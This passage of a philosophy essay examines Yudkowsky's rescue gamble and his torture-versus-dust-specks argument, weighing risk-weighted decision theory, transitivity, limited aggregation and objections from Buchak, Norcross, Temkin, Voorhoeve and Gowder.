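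In the comments on *Allais Malaise*, Yudkowsky mentions a different reason to value certainty, which is that it lets people plan ahead. Someone who knows that $24,000 will arrive in five years can borrow against it today. He calls this by far the strongest argument for treating the usual Allais answers as reasonable. In a slow rescue, a hospital that knew 400 patients were coming could prepare for them, and this benefit would belong in the calculation, but there is no such benefit if the result arrives at once.

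### Weighting the risk itself

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects independence. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to the worse possibilities, even when they agree on the probabilities and how good each outcome is. Her formula starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well.

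If every life counts the same, the worst outcome of Yudkowsky's gamble is that nobody is saved, and there is a 90% chance of saving 500 people instead. The gamble is therefore worth r(0.9) × 500, and the sure option, which saves 400, is better only when r(0.9) is below 0.8. A weight that low requires a good deal of caution. Squaring the probability, a common way to illustrate the theory, gives a weight of 0.81, so the gamble is still better by 405 to 400. The sure option is better only if the probability is raised to a power above about 2.12.

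The threshold is still 0.8 if we count deaths instead of lives saved. The worst outcome is then 500 deaths, so the gamble is worth −500 + r(0.9) × 500 and the sure option is worth −100. A person who follows Buchak's theory can therefore be risk-averse without showing a framing effect. In prospect theory, by contrast, the weights apply to gains and losses from a reference point that the wording can move.

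Her theory also permits the Allais pattern. With the weighting r(p) = p / (2.5 − 1.5p), a 90% chance of saving 500 is worth 391, less than the sure 400. But a 45% chance of saving 500 is worth 123, more than the 114 for a 50% chance of saving 400. Someone with these weights would face Gustafsson's adviser and pay the dollar, unless they can defend sticking to a plan.

So someone can accept that every life counts the same and still refuse the gamble. But it is hard to see whom this caution helps, because when nobody knows who the 400 are, it lowers every person's chance of living by ten percentage points.

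### Four lives or five billion

A commenter on "Circular Altruism" proposed an extreme version of the choice: save 4 lives for certain, or take a 9 in 10 billion chance of saving 5 billion. The gamble has the higher expected value, 4.5 lives, but would succeed only about once in 1.1 billion tries. Yudkowsky had persuaded the commenter, who now chose the gamble in both cases but doubted that Yudkowsky would.

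A person with even a slight aversion to risk can consistently take the 90% chance of saving 500 lives and refuse the gamble on 5 billion. If value is the number of lives raised to a power, any power below about 0.994 favours the sure 4, whereas the power must be below 0.47 to favour the sure option in the original problem. In Buchak's theory, raising probabilities to a power of 1.006 is enough to favour the sure 4, compared with 2.12 for the sure option in the original problem. Someone who counts every life equally and multiplies by the unadjusted probability has to accept both gambles.

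The argument from individual chances leads to the same conclusion. If the sure option would save 4 people chosen at random from the 5 billion, each person has 8 chances in 10 billion of being saved under that option and 9 in 10 billion under the gamble. All 5 billion are therefore slightly better off with the gamble.

Carlsmith defends taking a gamble that will probably fail by breaking it into steps. Suppose a person is indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or none. Starting from one life saved for certain, seven such tosses give a 0.8% chance of saving 128 people. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 offers a higher chance of saving more people, so this person should prefer it to saving one life for certain. If they accept each toss but refuse the whole series, they will want to change their plan partway through, much like the player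 in the Allais game.

After thirty tosses, a certainty of saving 4 lives becomes a 9.3 in 10 billion chance of saving about 4.3 billion, which is very close to the commenter's gamble. But the result depends heavily on the terms of each toss. Someone who asked for 2.1 times as many lives each time, instead of twice as many, would want about 19 billion by the end and would turn down the 5 billion. The chain therefore helps most with moderately long odds, because a small reluctance at each toss adds up to less over fewer tosses.

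Carlsmith also sees the danger that, if value has no upper limit, the same reasoning justifies giving up any certain good for even a tiny chance of a large enough one. He calls this a red flag and says it is one reason he is interested in limits on how good an outcome can be. He also insists that a reasonable gamble that fails is still a loss, and that its being reasonable doesn't excuse having stopped trying to improve the odds.

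### When the probabilities are guesses

Yudkowsky stipulates the 90% chance, but outside a thought experiment someone has to estimate it. A reader of Carlsmith's essay wondered whether this explains why the sure option is appealing. In an emergency, a rescuer who is almost certain of saving one person probably has a clear reason to think so, while a 1% chance of saving 1,000 could easily be a miscalculation. The reader found the gamble much more appealing after imagining having time to confirm the 1%.

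Yudkowsky accepts in *Allais Malaise* that if the gambles are untrustworthy, the real probabilities are not the stated ones, and any answer could be right. If every life counts the same, the rescue gamble is better as long as its real chance of success is above 80%. It is therefore still better if there is less than a one in nine chance that the plan is worthless and the 90% figure is wishful thinking. The "certain" rescue can also fail, and if it really has a 95% chance of saving the 400, the gamble is better with any chance of success above 76%.

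People who refuse to estimate a probability still act as if it fell within some range. Carlsmith imagines a gardener who wants to take a walk but has heard that deer may eat the garden. If saving the garden is worth ten walks, going out makes sense only if the chance of deer is below 10%, so a gardener who goes is acting as if it were, whatever they say about probability. Similarly, an official who counts lives equally and turns down the 90% chance is acting as if it were below 80%.

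If the stated chance is 90%, a moderate error in that estimate doesn't change the answer. In the commenter's version, the stated chance is 9 in 10 billion and the break-even point is 8 in 10 billion, so an error of one in 10 billion is enough to reverse the answer. Nobody can estimate a rescue's chance of success that precisely.

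## Torture and dust specks: when preferences run in a circle

In the rescue problem, people answer the same question differently when its wording changes. In Yudkowsky's argument about torture and dust specks, the wording stays the same, and each option is a number of people who all suffer a given harm for certain. Someone can give a steady answer to each comparison and still have preferences that run in a circle, with each option preferred to the next and the last preferred to the first.

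Circular preferences are harder to fix than a framing effect. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents wanted their two answers to agree once they saw that the options were the same. In a circle the options are different, so people can notice the conflict and still not know which preference to drop.

### The chain in numbers

In Yudkowsky's original question, *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, 3^^^3 people got dust specks. That number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 layers. A tower of only five 3s is bigger than a googolplex, the number in "Circular Altruism". Using a googolplex makes it possible to count the steps.

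Fifty years is about 1.58 billion seconds. Each multiplication by a googol adds 100 of a googolplex's 10^100 zeros, so a googolplex contains 10^98 factors of a googol. If each step multiplies the number of people by a googol, the chain can run like this:

| Step | Number of people | Harm to each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 50 years of torture |
| 1 | 10^100 | 50 years less one second |
| 2 | 10^200 | 50 years less two seconds |
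| About 1.58 billion | 1 followed by about 158 billion zeros | One second of torture |
| 10^98 − 1 | A googolplex divided by a googol | Two dust specks |
| 10^98 | A googolplex | One dust speck |

Shortening the torture uses a negligible share of the steps. The rest can go to making the pain milder, so no single step has to make a difference that anyone could feel.

Someone who accepts every step but still prefers a googolplex of specks to one torture will go in a circle. Starting at the specks, they would rather have two specks each for far fewer people, so they move up a row. They keep moving up, because each move seems to them an improvement, until they reach one person's 50 years of torture. They prefer the specks to that, so they move back. Like Yudkowsky's drive from San Jose back to San Jose, this ends where it began, with specks in the eyes of the same googolplex people.

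The argument needs three premises:

1. At every step, the slightly worse harm to fewer people is better than the slightly milder harm to a googol times as many.
2. "Better than" is transitive.
3. Harms to different people add up, so that enough extra victims can always make up for a slightly milder harm.

The third premise is what supports the first, and people who reject it usually do so at particular steps.

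### Whether every step holds

Few people dispute the steps at the top of the table. If someone would rather inflict 50 years less a second on a googol people than the full 50 years on one, Yudkowsky gives up on them. The last step, from two specks to one, is nearly as easy to accept. Most of the dispute concerns the steps between a brief torture and a mild irritation, which the post covers only with a remark about reducing the discomfort very gradually. Fifty years of torture destroys a life, while a second of it with no after-effects may not, and a speck certainly doesn't.

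In *Comparing Harms*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross (1997) uses familiar injuries for the intermediate steps. One death is better than some number of mutilations, which are better than a larger number of somewhat lesser injuries, and so on through broken ankles and mild sprains to mild headaches. He points out that it would be strange to say anything worse than a headache is worse than any number of headaches, because one mild sprain would then be worse than billions of headaches. Anyone who rejects that has accepted the last step and must find an earlier one to reject. Norcross thinks the most likely candidate is the step from death to mutilation, but rejecting it would mean that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everybody in the universe.

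Someone who believes in a threshold between torture and trivial harm has to reject a step in the chain of comparisons connecting them. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky finds a sharp boundary implausible, because moving a single atom by the smallest possible distance could then change a harm from trivial to infinitely important. He also objects that strict priority would leave lesser values with no influence, and borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Peter Norvig. In Isaac Asimov's stories, the First Law of Robotics forbids robots to harm people or let them come to harm. If robots gave this law strict priority, the other laws would never affect their behaviour, because there would always be some tiny risk of harm to consider first.

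This is a strong objection to strict priority when outcomes are uncertain. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) develops it in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, using an argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Suppose we can either spare everyone on Earth a stubbed toe or have an almost infinitely small chance of preventing one torture. Strict priority favours the second option, which is hard to believe. If sparing the toes is better on one planet, it seems better on every planet, however many there are. With enough planets, the tiny chances add up to about one torture prevented, and a huge number of stubbed toes outweighs it. A defender of the threshold can still reject the step from each planet to all of them, since it assumes that small harms add up.

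One reader who replied to Bentham's Bulldog defends the threshold with physics and physiology. The reader argues that one gamma ray can dislodge an electron but a trillion radio waves can't, and that torture activates nerve fibres and brain circuits that a speck does not. This is a fair reason to think that pain changes in kind as it gets worse. But nobody claims that a googolplex of specks adds up to anyone experiencing torture, and a difference between nerve fibres doesn't settle which outcome is worse.

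A more promising defence is that the threshold is vague. Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap. Perhaps the steps from torture to specks mislead people in the same way. But each step in the heap argument relies on the claim that one grain makes no difference, while each of Yudkowsky's steps relies on the claim that a googol times as many victims makes an outcome worse. His claim remains plausible even where nobody can say whether the pain still counts as torture.

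### Questioning transitivity

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin use similar chains to question transitivity. Their chains concern one person's pain, so an objection to adding up harms across people doesn't apply to them. In the version Norcross discusses, life A includes two years of excruciating torture, life B four years of slightly milder torture, and each later life has a slightly milder pain for twice as long. Life Y has a mildly annoying hangnail for more than 32 million years. Each life seems worse than the one before. Yet Temkin holds that a hangnail, however long it lasts, is preferable to two years of torture.

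Norcross distrusts this last judgement because nobody can imagine 32 million years. Two years of such a life is the same share as 2.6 minutes of an 80-year life. He doubts that life A would seem worse than Y if the torture came in ten-second bursts, one every five years.

He also attacks Temkin's account of why the torture is worse. Temkin suggests that two years of torture might score 7 for badness, while a hangnail never scores more than 1, however long it lasts. But if B is worse than A, it must score above 7, and C must score higher still. By the end of the chain, the hangnail must score above 7 too, unless one of the steps made things better. This argument refutes the scoring model, but it assumes that each life has a fixed amount of badness, whatever one compares it with. Temkin thinks transitivity is appealing because of this same assumption, which he is prepared to question.

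One form of the Rachels–Temkin argument has a simpler fault. Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Defending transitivity against zeno's paradox*, compare it to the ancient puzzle in which Achilles never catches the tortoise. Ever smaller reductions in pain need not reach the mild end. If pain falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25, with each drop half the last, it never gets below 50. Yudkowsky's chain avoids this problem if its reductions have a fixed size, as when each step shortens the torture by a second.

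Giving up transitivity creates serious problems. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion mild headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches, and the headaches better than the death, then whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

Bentham's Bulldog adds a puzzle about combinations. If A is better than B, B than C, and C than A, then having A and B comes out both better and worse than having B and C, depending on how the items are matched. Matching A against B and B against C makes the first pair better on both counts, but matching B against B and A against C makes the second pair better on one count and equal on the other. The 2017 paper *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* varies the Rachels–Temkin chains by mixing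 good and bad experiences. It concludes that opponents of transitivity must either call something good worse than something that isn't good or give up the idea of goodness altogether.

Rejecting the transitivity of "better than" doesn't remove the awkward sharp boundary for someone who prefers the specks, a point Bentham's Bulldog credits to the philosopher Theron Pummer. For each level of pain, we can ask whether some number of people suffering it would be worse than one person's 50 years of torture. At the level of torture the answer is yes, since two such tortures are worse than one. At the level of specks, the objector says no. The answer therefore has to change somewhere between two levels that differ only slightly. This argument doesn't need transitivity, because it compares each level directly with the torture rather than with the next level.

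These arguments make transitivity a poor premise to give up. The philosopher Shelly Kagan reaches a similar view in *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015). He agrees with Temkin that transitivity conflicts with other judgements many people hold. Most of the examples don't incline him to deny transitivity, though he finds one, involving infinity, particularly troubling.

### Adding up harms to different people

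The comment *How bad is the torture option?* estimates how many dust specks would be as bad as fifty years of torture. It supposes that people have ten perceptions a second and that a moment of torture is 524,288 times as bad as a speck, which would make the torture equal to about 8 quadrillion specks. (The comment arrives at a tenth of this because it mistakenly leaves out the multiplication by ten.) On this estimate, a googolplex of specks would far outweigh the torture. But the calculation assumes both of the disputed points, that specks and torture belong on one scale and that specks to different people add up.

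The philosophers T. M. Scanlon, Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve allow such addition only within limits. Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* summarises Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, under which some gains and losses are too small to count when others have much more at stake. Kamm holds that each person who is otherwise fine has a duty to put up with something like a sore throat if that would save a life. By the same reasoning, each of the googolplex people ought to accept a speck to spare a stranger 50 years of torture, since none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as the victim's.

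Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turns this into a rule. A smaller harm counts against a larger one only if it is close enough in size to be relevant. Enough people facing life in bed can therefore outweigh one person's death, but no number of people facing a very minor harm can. Voorhoeve tests relevance by asking whether a person could reasonably choose to avoid the smaller harm themselves instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. For example, someone may save their own arm instead of a stranger's life, but may not let the stranger die to avoid a sore throat.

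Under this rule, every step in the chain is acceptable, because neighbouring harms are always close in size, yet sparing one person from torture still takes priority over preventing the specks. Pairwise choices made under the rule therefore form the same circle. Voorhoeve can reply that his rule concerns what one ought to do and doesn't rank outcomes from better to worse. Whether a claim is relevant depends on which other claims compete with it, so a preference between two options can change when a third appears. This explains the circle without denying that "better than" is transitive. But an official who followed the rule and received the options two at a time could still approve billions of changes and end up with the original plan.

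Later work has complicated the status of small harms. In *How to count sore throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé (2025) discuss Kamm's case of choosing between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a sore throat. They defend tossing a coin, because choosing on the basis of the sore throat would deprive one person of a fair 50% chance of living, which they argue no number of sore throats can outweigh. Since this argument rests on fairness to that person, it could hold even if sore throats added up in the ordinary way.

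Norcross defends adding by pointing to speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles an hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, but it would somewhat inconvenience a great many drivers. Most people don't think the country is obliged to impose one, so they already accept some deaths in exchange for small benefits to many. The victims are unknown in advance, but Norcross denies that this matters. He argues that a governor who bombed a city to kill a handful of survivors would act just as wrongly even if nobody could tell who they had been.

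The comparison with driving is closest if anyone might turn out to be the victim. Suppose a lottery among a googolplex people decides who is tortured. Each person can then avoid a guaranteed speck by accepting a one-in-a-googolplex chance of torture, which is far smaller than the risk people take whenever they leave the house, so everyone has reason to prefer the lottery. This argument no longer applies if the victim is already known, because that person bears the whole risk. Kamm's and Voorhoeve's limits are most persuasive in that case.

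### Hiccups and a shark attack

*Feeling Moral*, the book version, omits the chain. In it, Yudkowsky writes that anyone who assigns any negative value to hiccups must agree, "on pain of decision-theoretic incoherence", that some number of hiccups would be as bad as sharks slowly tearing a person apart.

Transitivity alone doesn't support this. Suppose someone prefers whichever outcome has fewer shark attacks and, if the attacks are equal, whichever has fewer hiccups. They give hiccups a negative value, and their ranking is transitive, so it never runs in a circle. Yet no number of hiccups is as bad to them as one attack. Their ranking does violate continuity, another axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth taking to avoid a less bad one.

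Even the full set of axioms doesn't imply that enough hiccups would be worse than a shark attack. If the first hiccup has a badness of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, then any number of hiccups totals less than 1, while a shark attack could have a badness of 10. A person with these values can consistently maximise expected utility. They would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shark attack, with an expected badness of 0.01, to prevent the first hiccup. The lesser harm therefore does affect their decisions, which answers Yudkowsky's complaint about strict priority in this case.

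The hiccup argument needs a strong form of premise 3. If every hiccup has the same badness h, and a shark attack has a finite badness s, then more than s/h hiccups are worse than the attack. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky defends equal weights by arguing that the value of saving one life doesn't depend on how many people exist on the other side of the planet or the universe, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that a speck in one person's eye should not matter less because strangers in distant galaxies have specks too. This is a good objection to counting each additional hiccup for less, because after a few dozen, one more would count for almost nothing, however unpleasant it was for the person who had it. But it is a moral argument, and someone who rejects it may be wrong without being incoherent.

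### Gowder's objection

Paul Gowder's reply to "Circular Altruism", *Knowing your argumentative limitations*, applies this kind of criticism to the whole argument. Gowder argues that Yudkowsky has shown at most that utilitarianism conflicts with the conviction that the specks are the lesser evil. The conflict doesn't show which belief is false. Gowder thinks people hold both because of their intuitions, so the argument gives them no more reason to drop the conviction than to drop utilitarianism. He considers the reply that utilitarianism agrees with many intuitions and conflicts with only a few, but says it isn't obvious that the strength of intuitions can be added up that way.

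Yudkowsky replies that even basic rules of logic are intuitions, and that removing all intuitions would leave "a rock" rather than a perfect philosopher. He describes morality as the project of making intuitions systematic, using general ones to correct particular ones. A person who refused to correct any particular intuition would be like a caveperson running in circles.

That method is reasonable, but it doesn't determine in advance which intuition to reject. Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason to favor general principles. If intuitions are right 90% of the time, a true principle that covers 100 cases will seem wrong in about ten of them, so an apparent counterexample is weak evidence against a principle. But a principle that holds in every ordinary case and fails only for enormous numbers would seem wrong about as often.

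Yudkowsky's better evidence is the research on how badly people handle quantities, which counts against any confident feeling about a googolplex of specks. But psychology also gives a reason to doubt the steps. In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample*, Voorhoeve argues that people compare pains using a shortcut based on similarity. When two pains are almost equally intense, people ignore the small difference and decide by duration. When the intensities are far apart, as with torture and a hangnail, they decide by intensity. If people use the same shortcut with numbers of victims, they will approve each of Yudkowsky's steps partly because they have ignored the small difference in intensity, the only respect in which the milder harm is better. Over 10^98 steps, those ignored differences add up to the whole difference between torture and a speck.
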